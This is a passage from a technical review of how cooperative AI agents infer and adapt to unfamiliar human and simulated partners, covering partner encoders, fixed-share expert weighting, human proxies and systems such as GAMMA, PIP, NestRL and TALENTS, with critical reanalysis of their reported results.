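With scores adjusted in this way, *JaxAHT* compared two partner encoders, MeLIBA and LIAM, with a recurrent policy that has no partner model. All three played with unfamiliar partners, some of them hand-written. MeLIBA did substantially better than the plain policy in two Overcooked layouts. The encoders made little difference in a foraging game, and both did markedly worse than the plain policy in a small version of the card game Hanabi. The developers hypothesize that an encoder helps when partners take distinct roles, because the best response to a cook who carries onions is very different from the best response to one who serves.

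The agent may also do badly because it ends up in situations it has never seen. Gessler and colleagues argue that this causes most of the failures between unfamiliar partners in the original Overcooked, and they conclude that the game is a poor test of coordination. Their main evidence is the experiment described earlier, in which agents trained only with themselves but started from states that had come up in games between different agents. They collected these by saving every tenth state from games between all the pairs, and repeated this ten times during training. Starting from these states removed more than half of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners in two of the three layouts that had a large gap, which supports their claim for those two layouts.

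The same change helped much less in the six layouts designed for OvercookedV2, where one cook can have information about the recipe that the other lacks. An agent that has seen every arrangement of the kitchen still can't tell what an unfamiliar partner means by leaving an onion on the middle counter. In Demo Cook Simple, the average score with an unfamiliar partner rose from 36 to 112. In the other five layouts it was 60 or lower even after the change, while the same agents scored between 137 and 192 when paired with themselves.

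Jing and colleagues used these six layouts as their familiar kitchens, so wider coverage of situations probably wouldn't have been enough to fix their agents' performance. It might have helped PALM more, because in the reaching task its robot had little reason during training to push anyone into the quarter of the circle where the new targets lie.

### Giving the agent the true type

An experimenter can separate errors of inference from errors of response by doing the inference for the agent. Let J(z) be the score that the policy earns with a certain partner when it receives the vector z. Let ẑ be the agent's own estimate, z* the correct description of the partner, and J_BR the score of a best response. Then

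J_BR − J(ẑ) = [J_BR − J(z*)] + [J(z*) − J(ẑ)]

The first bracket is what the agent loses even when it knows its partner's type, and the second is what it loses by having to infer that type. Suppose Bob trained with 20 of the 24 codes, meets an Alice who uses one of the other four, and scores 2 points. If the experimenter gives him her code in advance, in the form his policy expects, he scores 10. A best response would score 16. Bob loses 6 points because he is bad at using a code he hasn't practised, and 8 because he has to work the code out. Not all of those 8 points are lost through mistakes, since even the careful Bob of the first section lost 3 points while he learned the code.

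With a learned encoder, nobody knows the correct z for an unfamiliar partner, and there may not be one. The experimenter can freeze the policy, try many values of z with that partner, and keep the one that scores highest. If that score is high, the policy can handle this partner and the encoder is failing to produce the right z. If no value of z scores well, a better encoder won't help. The search needs a simulator, and the best z may have scored well by chance, so its score should come from a fresh set of games.

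An agent that knows its partner's true type can still do badly in unfamiliar situations, and the test above counts the resulting losses as errors of response. To separate these losses from other errors of response, the experimenter can save situations from games with the new partner and resume play from them with a familiar one. If the agent does just as badly, the new partner's strategy is not the main problem.

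He and colleagues' comparison with RMA already includes a policy suited to the true-type test, because RMA's first stage trains one that receives each user's itch position as input. An experimenter could give that policy the true itch positions of the unfamiliar users and measure how far its score falls.

*Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) comes close to such a test, although the robot still had to find out how each simulated patient moved. The patients differ in how hard and how fast they want the robot to touch them, and in how much they mind repeated new contacts. The robot doesn't have to infer these preferences, because they are part of its observations. Hinckeldey and colleagues trained it with the five patients who gave the most weight to speed and tested it with 625 others. Its score fell significantly, almost entirely because it failed to meet the new patients'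 preferences, presumably because it had practised with only five sets of preferences. The drop was significantly smaller when they trained it with more patients or drew the training and test patients at random from the same population.

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) examined the inference directly in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*. They trained a recurrent policy in Overcooked with partners who worked at different speeds on two jobs, preparing ingredients and serving soup. The policy had an extra action that set which job the partner did. Some of the partners' speeds in the tests were new. They fitted linear probes, simple models that predict a quantity from a network's internal state, to the policy's memory. The probes could not recover the partner's speeds at the start of an episode, but they became more accurate as play went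 on. The policy also tended to give partners the job they were faster at, so it was using at least some of this information.

These partners differed from the training partners in only two numbers, a much smaller change than the switch from learned to hand-written cooks. The probes were considerably less accurate when the policy had trained with the same variety of partners but had no control over their jobs. Training with varied partners may therefore not be enough to teach an agent to infer their types if it has little use for them.

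## What makes human partners harder to read?

Mon-Williams and colleagues varied only the partners' speed, but a person differs from a simulated cook in pace, mistakes, habits and readiness to change plans, all at once. Some of these differences leave the agent with less evidence about its partner, while others lead it to infer the wrong type.

### Pace, mistakes and habits

The idle fetcher example uses an estimate from *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, the paper on the TALENTS system, that a person takes three or four actions in the time an agent takes ten. Suppose the same ratio holds for whole tasks in the kitchen. If a simulated fetcher completes ten tasks, eight of them with onions, the odds in favour of the fetcher type are 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1. In the same time a person completes perhaps four tasks, three of them with onions, so the odds are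 only 4², or 16 to 1.

Slowness also changes how a partner's behaviour looks, and the change depends on the game. For *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) recorded 20 people playing Lunar Lander, where the player lands a spacecraft using a main engine and two side thrusters. People pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second, against 6.12 for agents trained in the usual way, but held each press about six times as long. The thrusters were therefore off for almost the same share of the time, 70% for people and 71% for agents. An encoder that relied on this share would miss the difference in pace, while one that relied on how often the partner presses a key would get inputs far outside its training range. In the kitchen, slowness means standing still, which made the idle fetcher look like a server.

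People also make more mistakes, and some make many more than others. In the lander game, people averaged 77 points with a standard deviation of 211, while the agents averaged 286 with a standard deviation of 8, because some people landed consistently and others hardly ever did. A single assumed error rate fits such a group badly. Bob's model assumes that Alice is right nine times in ten, so each match multiplies his odds by 27. If she is right only seven times in ten and sends each wrong letter one time in ten, each match should multiply them by 7. After two matching rounds, his odds have risen 729-fold when they should have risen 49-fold. His odds will also be wrong if her mistakes depend on each other, for instance if she repeats her last letter whenever she loses track of her code.

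People's habits are harder to anticipate because most simulated partners learn by maximising reward, which tends to remove any habit that lowers the score, while people keep such habits. On a measure of how unevenly players used the left and right thrusters, people averaged 0.34 and the agents 0.17. If a cook always walks clockwise round the counter, even when the other way is shorter, an encoder may infer that the cook is heading for a different job.

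### Training with delayed partners

Simmons and colleagues tried to build some of these limits into simulated partners. On average, each partner sees the game 80 to 110 milliseconds late, needs another 60 to 80 milliseconds to press a key, and then can't begin a new action for 120 to 150 milliseconds. It must hold each press for at least 80 milliseconds, and it doesn't notice a change in speed or tilt until the change reaches a threshold. The average delays and the thresholds differ between partners, and the delays also vary from one action to the next. Within these limits, each partner learns to land the craft by ordinary reinforcement learning.

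The constrained partners played more like people than the unconstrained agents did. They pressed the side thrusters 1.62 times a second. On a statistical distance that combines 22 features of play, they were 4.12 from the human group, compared with 7.41 for the unconstrained agents. Two random halves of the human group were about 1.19 apart. But the constrained partners varied too little. The average length of their main-engine presses had a standard deviation of 49 milliseconds across partners, compared with 171 across people. Their idle time and how evenly they used the two sides were also less like people's than the unconstrained agents' were, so the limits seem to reproduce people's pace better than their habits.

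In the teaming test, the ego agent controls the main engine and its partner controls the side thrusters, so neither can land alone. The ego agent is a recurrent policy whose input includes its partner's last action. Simmons and colleagues trained four kinds of ego agent, each with a different family of partners: the constrained partners, a population of agents that train with one another (PBT, for population-based training), agents saved at three stages of their training (FCP, for fictitious co-play), and a single partner that learns alongside the ego agent (MARL, for multi-agent reinforcement learning). They trained ten ego agents of each kind and paired each one with 15 new partners from every family.

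| Family the agent trained with | Score with new partners from that family | Score with the other three families | Change | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 203.4 | 266.6 | +63.1 | +23.1 to +125.3 |
| PBT | 277.9 | 242.9 | −34.9 | −58.3 to −15.8 |
| FCP | 280.1 | 232.6 | −47.6 | −70.7 to −28.9 |
| MARL | 242.7 | 222.7 | −19.9 | −51.1 to +5.5 |

Only the agents trained with constrained partners score higher with unfamiliar families than with their own, largely because constrained partners are the hardest to play with. Every kind of agent scored lowest with them. The agents trained with them therefore meet only easier partners in unfamiliar families, which raises their score, while the other agents meet the hardest family, which lowers theirs. Leaving constrained partners out of the published averages roughly corrects for this. The PBT agents then lose about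 10 points with unfamiliar families, the FCP agents lose about 22, and the MARL agents gain about 5.

Comparisons with the same partners are more informative. With partner families that neither kind of agent had trained with, the agents trained with constrained partners did about as well as the PBT and FCP agents and beat the MARL agents by 27.5 points. With new constrained partners, they beat the FCP agents by 20.8 points, though the interval runs from 0.1 to 43.7, and their 10.5-point lead over the PBT agents could be due to chance. Training with slow, inconsistent partners therefore did not hurt performance with quick ones, and it may have helped somewhat with slow ones.

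The 20 participants played alone, and no people took part in the teaming test. A planned study will have 100 people play with the four kinds of agent.

### Partners who adapt back

Unlike people, the constrained partners also never change their policies in response to the ego agent. Suppose Alice sends B for 3 and C for 2, while Bob reads them the other way round. After a wrong guess, Bob learns her code and swaps his readings of B and C. But Alice has seen his guess, so she swaps the letters too. If only one of them had swapped, they would now agree. Because both did, they are still mismatched, and they will stay that way if both swap after every mistake.

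People also differ in how they adapt. Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, describe a person and a robot who each add blocks to a tower, with the robot earning reward when the towers match. A collaborative person copies the robot's last choice, a competitive one avoids it, and an independent one ignores it. They write this as

zⁱ⁺¹ = f_p(zⁱ, τⁱ)

where zⁱ is the person's strategy in interaction i, τⁱ is what the robot experienced during it, and f_p is the rule by which person p changes strategy. The rule can change as well, for example when a collaborative person becomes competitive. To predict the next block, the robot therefore has to learn both what the person is doing now and how that person reacts.

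Parekh and Losey tested RILI in two studies with people. In a virtual game of tag, it learned from scratch to catch the participants. In the tower task, the robot first trained with simulated partners and then had 30 interactions to adapt to each person. RILI earned more reward than the rival methods in both studies. The tag result is weak evidence about distribution shift, because RILI had no simulated training partners from whom the participants could differ. Parekh and Losey also derive a lower bound on the robot's expected reward with new partners, but it assumes that these partners come from the same distribution as those already measured. The bound therefore guarantees nothing about the robot's reward with people if it has met only simulated partners.

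*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) explains why practice with fixed partners, however varied, can be the wrong preparation for partners who adapt. In its main task, two cooks must make one of three salads within 40 time steps. Each cook can reach only half the ingredients, so they have to agree on a recipe without speaking. A fixed partner has already chosen its recipe, so agents trained with fixed partners learn to wait, see what the partner picks up, and follow. Two such agents may wait for each other until time runs out.

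Biswas and colleagues' baseline agents, including versions of LIAM and LILI, succeeded about 95% of the time with fixed partners but only 35% to 56% of the time with adaptive ones. Four of the baselines committed to a recipe first in only 23% to 46% of episodes with the adaptive partner. They may have been able to recognise the goal of a partner that reveals it, but the adaptive partners were waiting for the agents to choose a recipe.

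The remedy is to train in levels. Each level-0 policy follows one recipe. Level-1 agents train with these policies and learn to wait and follow. The level-2 agent then trains with level-1 agents, whose policies no longer change, and learns to choose first. It succeeded in 82% of episodes with new level-1 partners. Biswas and colleagues also retrained the baseline architectures this way, which raised their success rates to between 68% and 92%, so the choice of training partners mattered more than the design of the encoder. Training two adapting agents together doesn't work as well, because they develop private signals. Pairs trained this way always succeeded with each other but only 19% of the time with partners from other training runs.

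A level-2 agent that leads may not need to infer much. It committed to a single recipe in 89% of episodes, and when it led, its partner's first ingredient fitted that recipe 84% of the time. Inference matters more in a harder version of the game, where each partner can make only some of the recipes. There the agent picks up an ingredient and watches how its partner responds. Partners that could use the ingredient typically began collecting their own after 12 steps, compared with 29 for partners that couldn't. The agent succeeded in 77% of episodes, mainly because its first choice suited the partner 87% of the time. When the first choice was unsuitable, the agent switched in 61% of episodes to something the partner could make, and succeeded in 21% of those, so it recovered from only about one in eight unsuitable first choices.

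Biswas and colleagues then had 25 people play the three-recipe game with the level-2 agent and with PACE, a baseline trained only with fixed partners. PACE's encoder is trained to identify which training partner it is playing with, so none of its labels is correct for a real person. Each person played ten episodes with each agent. The teams delivered the salad in 79.6% of episodes with the level-2 agent and 52.0% with PACE, a difference of about half a standard deviation (d = 0.48, p = 0.024). Success also rose over the five episodes of a round with the level-2 agent but stayed flat with PACE. The rise may have come from the agent adapting to people or from people learning to follow an agent that leads. PACE's extra training in identification was not enough to make up for training only with fixed partners.

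No learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with all possible adaptive partners in repeated games, according to a 2022 proof by Robert Loftin and Frans Oliehoek that Biswas and colleagues cite. NestRL models people as reasoning about their partner one level deep, which doesn't fit a person who just repeats whatever worked last time.

### Human proxies and real people

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a human proxy instead, which is a model trained to imitate recorded human play. The usual training method is behaviour cloning, in which the model learns to predict the action a person took in each recorded situation. A proxy reproduces some human mistakes and habits, but its policy is fixed.

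*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives one reason to distrust scores from tests with proxies for human partners. An agent trained with one behaviour-cloned model can exploit another in the test, because the two models are likely to share quirks that people don't have. Liang and colleagues therefore refused to use the proxy to assess agents trained in that way. A proxy can also get stuck in situations that the recordings don't cover, and it may represent only part of the range of human play. Unlike a person, it doesn't learn from its partner or take over the work when its partner is useless. Liang and colleagues note that when people take over, the gap between good and bad agents narrows in tests with real people.

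Their own system, GAMMA, addresses the narrowness of training populations. It trains an encoder and decoder on recorded games from people, simulated agents or both, then uses the decoder alone to generate partners. At the start of each training episode, it draws a random vector z, and the decoder plays as the partner that z describes. Vectors between those of known partners produce new partners with intermediate or combined strategies. GAMMA can also target human-like partners by encoding a small set of human games, averaging the resulting vectors and drawing each z from around that average. The agent that trains with these partners never receives z, so any inference about a real partner has to happen inside its own policy.

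Eighty people played one-minute games with nine agents in two Overcooked kitchens. The version of GAMMA aimed at people beat the best competing method by 60% in Counter Circuit and by 43% in a larger kitchen with both onions and tomatoes. There, agents trained directly with a standard simulated population scored 64, while those trained with partners that GAMMA generated from the same population scored 88. One participant noticed that after they began leaving onions on the counter to save time, the agent did the same. But the generated partners depend on the data used to train the generator. One simulated population never learned to use tomatoes, and the partners GAMMA generated from it didn't use them either.

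The best competing agent in the larger kitchen was trained with a behaviour-cloned model of people, although earlier studies had found this method inferior to training with simulated populations. Such a model can evidently be a useful training partner, even if it isn't a reliable test.

For *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) tested the same two agents with a proxy and with people. Their agent, IAD, has a manager that chooses one of five or six skills and a lower policy that acts on the chosen skill z. To stop all the skills from turning into the same behaviour, the lower policy earns an extra reward,

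r = KL( π(· | s, z) ‖ π(· | s) )

where π(· | s) is the average of the skills' action probabilities in state s, weighted by how likely the manager is to choose each skill. If the manager is equally likely to choose either of two skills, and one always moves left and the other always right, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. If both do the same thing, it is 0. Here z labels what the agent does and not what kind of partner it has, and nothing in this reward depends directly on the partner. Whether a skill suits a given partner depends on the manager, which learns from the team's score.

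The comparison agent, HiPT, is an earlier system that also chooses among skills. Of 30 recruits, 24 completed a session with each agent.

| Layout | With the proxy: HiPT / IAD | With people: HiPT / IAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 93 / 149 | 80 / 118 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 66 / 124 | 136 / 198 |
| Coordination Ring | 78 / 97 | 46 / 60 |
| Counter Circuit | 35 / 44 | 40 / 63 |
| Forced Coordination | 25 / 35 | 20 / 35 |

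Ahmad and colleagues report a 22% to 47% improvement with people, but the average scores in their table imply an improvement of 30% to 75%. They report neither the spread of the human scores nor a significance test, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

The two agents ranked in the same order with the proxy as with people in every layout, but their scores with the proxy were a poor predictor of their scores with people. In Asymmetric Advantages, where either cook can make soup alone, both agents scored far higher with people, perhaps because people did more of the work. In Coordination Ring, where the cooks easily block each other, both scored much lower with people. The games with people may have differed in length from those with the proxy, but that would probably have moved all the scores in the same direction.

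### Partners out of view

In all these kitchens the agent can see its partner the whole time. A robot in a real kitchen would often lose sight of the person, who could start a different job in the meantime. PIP, the system of Yang and colleagues, deals with this in a burrito-making game where each player sees only the 7 × 7 area around them. A separate recurrent network estimates the partner's current position, positions over the next 20 steps, actions over the next few steps and longer-term tendencies. The network learns from the partner's recorded positions and actions, but during play it has only the agent's own observations. When Yang and colleagues cut the connection between these estimates and the policy, scores fell, most of all with the partners who were out of view most often.

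A limited view also changes how the partner behaves. Yang and colleagues trained agents in a version of the game where everyone could see the whole kitchen, then tested them with partners who had a limited view. Even though the agents could still see everything, GAMMA scored 143, compared with 163 when it had trained and played with a limited view. GOAT, which searches for the generated partners that its agent handles worst, fell from 166 to 103. Yang and colleagues suggest that partners with a limited view search and wait more, which agents trained with partners who saw everything had not encountered. PIP scored about the same either way.

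Sixty-six people then played one two-minute game with each of the three agents, without knowing which was which. The people had the limited view too.

| Agent | Mean score | People who ranked it first | Adaptability rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMMA | 355.7 | 10 | 3.29 |
| GOAT | 370.4 | 8 | 3.11 |
| PIP | 476.0 | 48 | 4.89 |

PIP's score was 34% higher than GAMMA's and 29% higher than GOAT's. Yang and colleagues report effect sizes as rank-biserial correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and are 0 when people's preferences, weighted by rank, cancel out. For the preference ranking, the correlation was 0.62 against GAMMA and 0.67 against GOAT, both large effects. This evidence is stronger than that from the human tests of NestRL and IAD, because more than twice as many people took part and most preferred the same agent. But PIP differs from GAMMA in both the partners it trains with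 and the network that tracks the partner, and the human study didn't test the two differences separately. In simulation, each change helped on its own, and the two together helped more.

### Did the agents read people correctly?

Liang et al., Ahmad et al., Yang et al. and Biswas et al. all report that people did better with the new agent, but none reports how accurately the agent inferred a person's type. A team can score well because the agent inferred the person's type correctly, because the person adapted to the agent, or because the agent's usual behaviour happened to suit most people. Ratings of adaptability don't show which explanation is right either, since people can only judge the behaviour they see.

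Yang and colleagues measured inference with simulated partners. When a moving partner went out of view, their network located it more accurately than simple rules such as assuming it had kept going in the same direction. Ahmad and colleagues plot which skills their agent used as a person played, and the behaviour forms distinct clusters for different skills. The clusters are evidence that the skills differ, but they don't show how often the agent chose the right one for the person. Jha and colleagues came closest to measuring inference with people, but their participants were acting out known scripts.

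When people play spontaneously, nobody knows their true type, and they may not be able to describe it themselves. Researchers can still check narrower predictions. In the salad game, the first ingredient a person picks up usually shows which recipe they want, so researchers could use a probe to test whether the agent's latent vector predicts the recipe before that moment. Predictions are even easier to check in the burrito game, because the software tracks the person's location at all times, including when the agent can't see them.

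## Can weighting competing predictors replace the encoder?

An agent can also check predictions about its partner during play, because it sees each of the partner's actions right after the point where it could have predicted it. It can keep several predictors, score them all on every action, and rely on whichever has done best, so it doesn't need an encoder to interpret an unfamiliar trajectory. Researchers in online learning, which studies sequences of decisions with feedback after each one, call these predictors experts.

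In *Coordination With Humans Via Strategy Matching*, Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2022) built MESH, an early system of this kind for Overcooked. They sorted recorded games between people into strategies and trained a policy for each. Every policy both predicts what the person will do and proposes an action for the agent. MESH adds up each policy's prediction errors, counting older ones less, and blends the proposals, giving more weight to policies with lower totals. In two of five kitchens in a study with 125 people, teams performed better with MESH than with an agent trained with a single model of human play. The result may be modest partly because MESH's weights stay fairly even. With four strategies, a policy that never makes a prediction error gets a weight of only one third.

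### Exponential weights

The standard rule in online learning separates good experts from bad ones much faster. After each action, it updates the weight of every expert k:

w_k ← w_k × exp(−η ℓ_k), then rescale so that the weights sum to 1

Here ℓ_k is the expert's loss on that action, and η is the learning rate. A common choice is the log loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the expert gave to the action the partner took. With this loss, the rule multiplies the expert's weight by p^η. If η is 1, this means multiplying each weight by the likelihood of the latest action and rescaling. That is Bayes' rule, so the weights equal HBA's product posterior. A smaller η makes each observation count for less. With η at 1, when Alice's letter matches one code and contradicts another, the first code gains a factor of 27 over the second. With η at 0.2, the factor is about 1.9, so it takes five matches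 to have the effect of one match at η = 1.

Online learning adds a guarantee that holds whatever the partner does. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2013) explains it for η = 1 and the weighted average of the experts' predictions. The probability this average gives to a whole game is the average of the K experts' probabilities for that game, so it is at least 1/K of the best expert's. The regret, which is the average's total log loss minus the best expert's, is therefore at most ln K. For Bob's 24 codes it is at most 3.2, however long the game lasts. Unlike the theorem about HBA, the guarantee doesn't require Alice's true code to be on the list. But it ensures only that Bob will predict almost as well as the best code on his list, which may itself predict badly.

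The best single expert is also a poor standard if the partner changes. Suppose η is 0.2 and the right expert's loss is lower than its rival's by 0.5 per step. After 1,200 steps, their log-weights differ by 0.2 × 0.5 × 1,200 = 120, or odds of about 10⁵² to 1. If the partner then changes and the rival becomes the better predictor by the same margin, the rival needs another 1,200 steps to draw level, which takes until the end of a 2,400-step game.

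### Fixed share

In 1998, Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth published a remedy called fixed share. After each ordinary update, every expert gives up a fraction α of its weight, and the algorithm divides the total equally among all K experts:

w_k ← (1 − α) w_k + α/K

No expert's weight can now fall below α/K, so an expert that has predicted badly for a long time can regain weight quickly. Koolen and de Rooij show that when η is 1, this rule is also Bayesian updating, for a partner who draws a new type at random from the list with probability α before each step. The rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating if α is 0 and resets all weights to 1/K after every step if α is 1.

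Suppose Bob uses fixed share with α at 0.05 and η at 1, and Alice swaps B and C after round 8. Every code keeps a weight of at least 0.05/24, so her old code can never lead another by more than about 460 to 1. One round that reveals a 2 and one that reveals a 3 are enough to put her new code ahead, whereas the product posterior needed four contradicting rounds to bring the two level. But Bob also loses valid evidence about A and D, because fixed share returns weight to all 24 codes equally. A code that also swaps A and D therefore stays close behind her new one until a 1 or a 4 comes up.

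Herbster and Warmuth's guarantee compares the algorithm with someone who may change experts during the game. If that person divides T steps into m stretches and uses the best expert for each, the regret is at most

m ln K + (m − 1) ln(1/α) + (T − m) ln(1/(1 − α))

The first term is the extra loss from finding the right expert for each stretch, and the second is the extra loss from the changes. The third grows with every step on which nothing changes, so too high a sharing rate adds more loss the longer the game lasts. For Bob, with 16 rounds and one change, the best α is 1/15, and the bound is 10. He would lose about 7 on average if he knew both codes and when the change happened, and about 22 if he considered all four letters equally likely in every round. The guarantee therefore limits his loss to about 17, which is still useful. If he sets α to 0.4, the limit rises to 21.4, which is hardly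 better than considering all four letters equally likely.

### TALENTS

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* uses fixed share to identify partners in a harder version of Overcooked, with two recipes, three cooking stations and orders that expire. Its system, TALENTS, first trains an encoder and a decoder on 500 to 700 recorded games between simulated cooks, with 2,400 steps per game. The encoder reads 50 steps of play and outputs z, a vector of eight numbers. The decoder uses z and the current observation to predict the cook's next 50 high-level actions, such as picking up a plate.

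The developers then divide the latent space into clusters with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearest of K centres and moves the centres until they stop changing. They choose the K with the highest silhouette score, which measures how close vectors are to others in their own cluster compared with those in the nearest other cluster. In the kitchen called Open, this gave 11 clusters.

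Next, they train the cooperator. In each episode, the program picks a cluster and draws a z from it, and the decoder plays the partner that z describes. GAMMA generates its partners in much the same way, but its agent never learns which partner it has, whereas TALENTS's cooperator receives the cluster's label. For each action a, the cooperator calculates a score

l(o, a) + b(c, a)

where o is its observation and c is the cluster, and it favours actions with high scores. The bias b makes an action more or less attractive by the same amount in every situation. This makes sense in a kitchen where one type of partner never washes plates, so that washing becomes more useful at any time. It would not work for Bob. With one Alice he has to guess 2 on B and 3 on C, and with another the reverse, but a bias towards guessing 2 applies to both letters, and no set of scores and biases fits both codes.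 The developers also tried adding the cluster to the cooperator's observation instead, but the resulting behaviour differed less between partners and scored lower.

TALENTS doesn't use the encoder during play with a new partner. At every step it draws a z from each cluster, and the decoder uses each z to give a probability for each action the partner might take. The cooperator acts on the label of the cluster with the highest weight. Once the partner has acted, each cluster's loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave that action, and fixed share updates the weights. TALENTS therefore acts on one type at a time, whereas HBA averages over all of them, which allows Bob to pass on a new letter.

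### A memory of about five steps

The paper lists a learning rate of 0.2 and a sharing rate of 0.4, which is very high. Suppose one of the 11 clusters predicts the partner so well that its loss is lower than all the others' by 1 on every step. Its weight w settles where the update leaves it unchanged:

w = 0.6 × w / (w + (1 − w)e^(−0.2)) + 0.4/11

The leading cluster's weight is about 0.13, and each of the other ten has a weight of about 0.09, close to the starting weight of 1/11. More evidence doesn't raise the leader's weight further. The settings also include a "regret clipping" of 1.0. If this caps each loss at 1, losses can differ by at most 1, and no cluster's weight can exceed 0.13. Even without a cap, none could exceed 0.64.

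Because the weights are so nearly equal, the last few steps decide which cluster leads. Each step's influence shrinks by about 40% with every later step, so the last five steps account for about 92% of the total. If a different cluster starts to beat all the others by 1, it takes the lead after two steps. The game runs at ten steps a second, so five steps last half a second, and a person may take only one or two actions in that time.

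A much lower sharing rate would still let the agent recover from a change. If α is 1/2,399, the best value for one change in 2,400 steps, and the right cluster outperforms the others by 0.5 per step, that cluster's weight reaches 0.996. After a change, the new best cluster overtakes it in about 70 steps, or seven seconds.

The high sharing rate also makes the theoretical guarantee useless. *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2012) derives a regret bound for losses between 0 and 1, which would fit the capped version. For 11 experts, 2,400 steps and one change, the bound is about 160 with the best choice of rates. With TALENTS's rates it is about 6,200, which is more than the 2,400 an agent can lose in total. The bound also applies to the weighted average of the experts' losses, not to the loss of the single leader that TALENTS follows.

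TALENTS could still play well with a short memory if the best response depends mainly on what the partner is doing at that moment. But the agent would then be tracking the partner's current job more than identifying a lasting type.

### Scores with simulated partners

The developers trained TALENTS, GAMMA and an ordinary best response to a population, each with three families of partners. FCP partners are agents saved at different stages of training, members of the maximum entropy population (MEP) are rewarded for varied behaviour, and behaviour-preference cooks earn rewards or penalties for particular jobs, such as washing plates. They tested each method with 12 held-out behaviour-preference cooks. The table averages each method's scores over the three training families.

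| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Best response to the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 758 | 624 | 445 |
| Hallway | 640 | 542 | 420 |
| Ring | 604 | 384 | 422 |
| Forced Coordination | 42 | 39 | 62 |

TALENTS did best in three kitchens, most clearly in Ring, although the plain best response nearly matched it there (640 against 648) when both had trained with behaviour-preference cooks. In Forced Coordination, the plain best response came out ahead. The developers suggest that TALENTS and GAMMA trained with too many generated partners that did little, and in that kitchen an agent scores almost nothing without its partner's help. TALENTS also picks difficult partners more often during training, which makes the problem worse. An earlier version of the work, *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), found the same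 pattern, with a statistically significant lead for the plain best response in Forced Coordination.

In a test of fixed share, a partner with a different preference took over halfway through the game. A version of TALENTS that used exponential weights without sharing failed to update its belief about the partner and earned less in the second half than TALENTS did. The calculation above predicts this, because a lead that takes 1,200 steps to build can take 1,200 steps to undo. The test shows that some sharing helps when a partner changes suddenly, but it compares only a sharing rate of 0.4 with no sharing.

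For *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), Goel, Ellendula and colleagues ran the released code with three groups of behaviour-preference cooks in three of the kitchens, and their results were more mixed. TALENTS beat GAMMA in six of the nine combinations but beat their behaviour-preference baseline in only four, and the scores varied widely. In Forced Coordination, it lost to that baseline with all three groups. But when they paired four kinds of agent with one another in Open and Ring, TALENTS had the highest average in both.

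### The study with people

The developers recruited 119 people, who each played one four-minute game with each of the three agents, all in the same kitchen. They slowed the agents to roughly human speed. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either other agent (F(2, 166) = 5.76, p = 0.003 for the overall effect of the agent). People also rated TALENTS higher than the plain best response for fluency (F(2, 122) = 4.31, p = 0.02) and trust (F(2, 122) = 3.23, p = 0.04).

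The second number in each bracket depends on how many people were included in the analysis. For this design, 166 corresponds to 86 people and 122 to 64, so the developers seem to have left out more than a quarter of the participants from the scores and nearly half from the ratings. They excluded inactive players and dropped survey answers from people who failed attention checks. Such exclusions are common in online studies, but they mean the result applies to the more attentive participants.

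These scores are good evidence that people did better with TALENTS as a whole, but they don't show how much the fixed-share step contributed, because no one played with a version without it.

### Does the improvement come from the inference?

The developers expected an encoder to be brittle, but they report no test of the same cooperator with an encoder in place of fixed share. Such a test would take little extra work, because TALENTS already has a trained encoder. At each step, the encoder could read the last 50 steps, and the agent could use the cluster centre nearest to the resulting z. If replacing fixed share in this way lowered scores much more with unfamiliar partners than with familiar ones, the encoder would be the cause. A fair comparison would also vary how much history each method uses, since the encoder would have 50 steps and fixed share effectively has about five.

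The nearest thing to an encoder-based rival in the paper is E3T, from Yan, Guo and colleagues, in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*. Its training partner is a mixture of a copy of the agent itself and a policy that acts at random. One network encodes the partner's recent behaviour, another uses the result to predict the partner's next action, and the agent's policy receives the prediction. In what the TALENTS developers call preliminary experiments, the average scores across kitchens were:

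| Method | Average score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| TALENTS | 606 | 28 |
| E3T | 549 | 25 |
| GAMMA | 374 | 25 |
| Best response to the population | 344 | 24 |
| PACE | 313 | 18 |

TALENTS's lead over E3T is about one and a half times the standard error of the difference, so it could be due to chance. The two agents also train with different partners, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how they infer a partner's type. Still, E3T, which encodes recent behaviour, did nearly as well as TALENTS with unfamiliar partners, and far better than GAMMA, which has no explicit inference. PACE, which learns to identify its training partners, did poorly, but its result is weaker evidence about encoders in general. The developers attribute it to PACE being designed to adapt over several episodes, when here it had only one.

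Another experiment varied the number of clusters in Open.

| Clusters | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 651 | 28 |
| 2 | 702 | 12 |
| 4 | 620 | 39 |
| 8 | 741 | 79 |
| 11 | 866 | 15 |
| 14 | 725 | 41 |
| 16 | 649 | 26 |

With one cluster there is nothing to infer, so the rise from 651 to 866 is the best evidence that inference helps. But 4 and 16 clusters did no better than one, and the score falls by 141 points between 11 clusters and 14. The silhouette score selected 11, so perhaps the cooks in this kitchen fall into about 11 groups. Some of the peak could be luck, since the result for 8 clusters has a standard error of 79. The number of clusters also affects which partners the cooperator practises with, so even a real peak may not come entirely from better inference.

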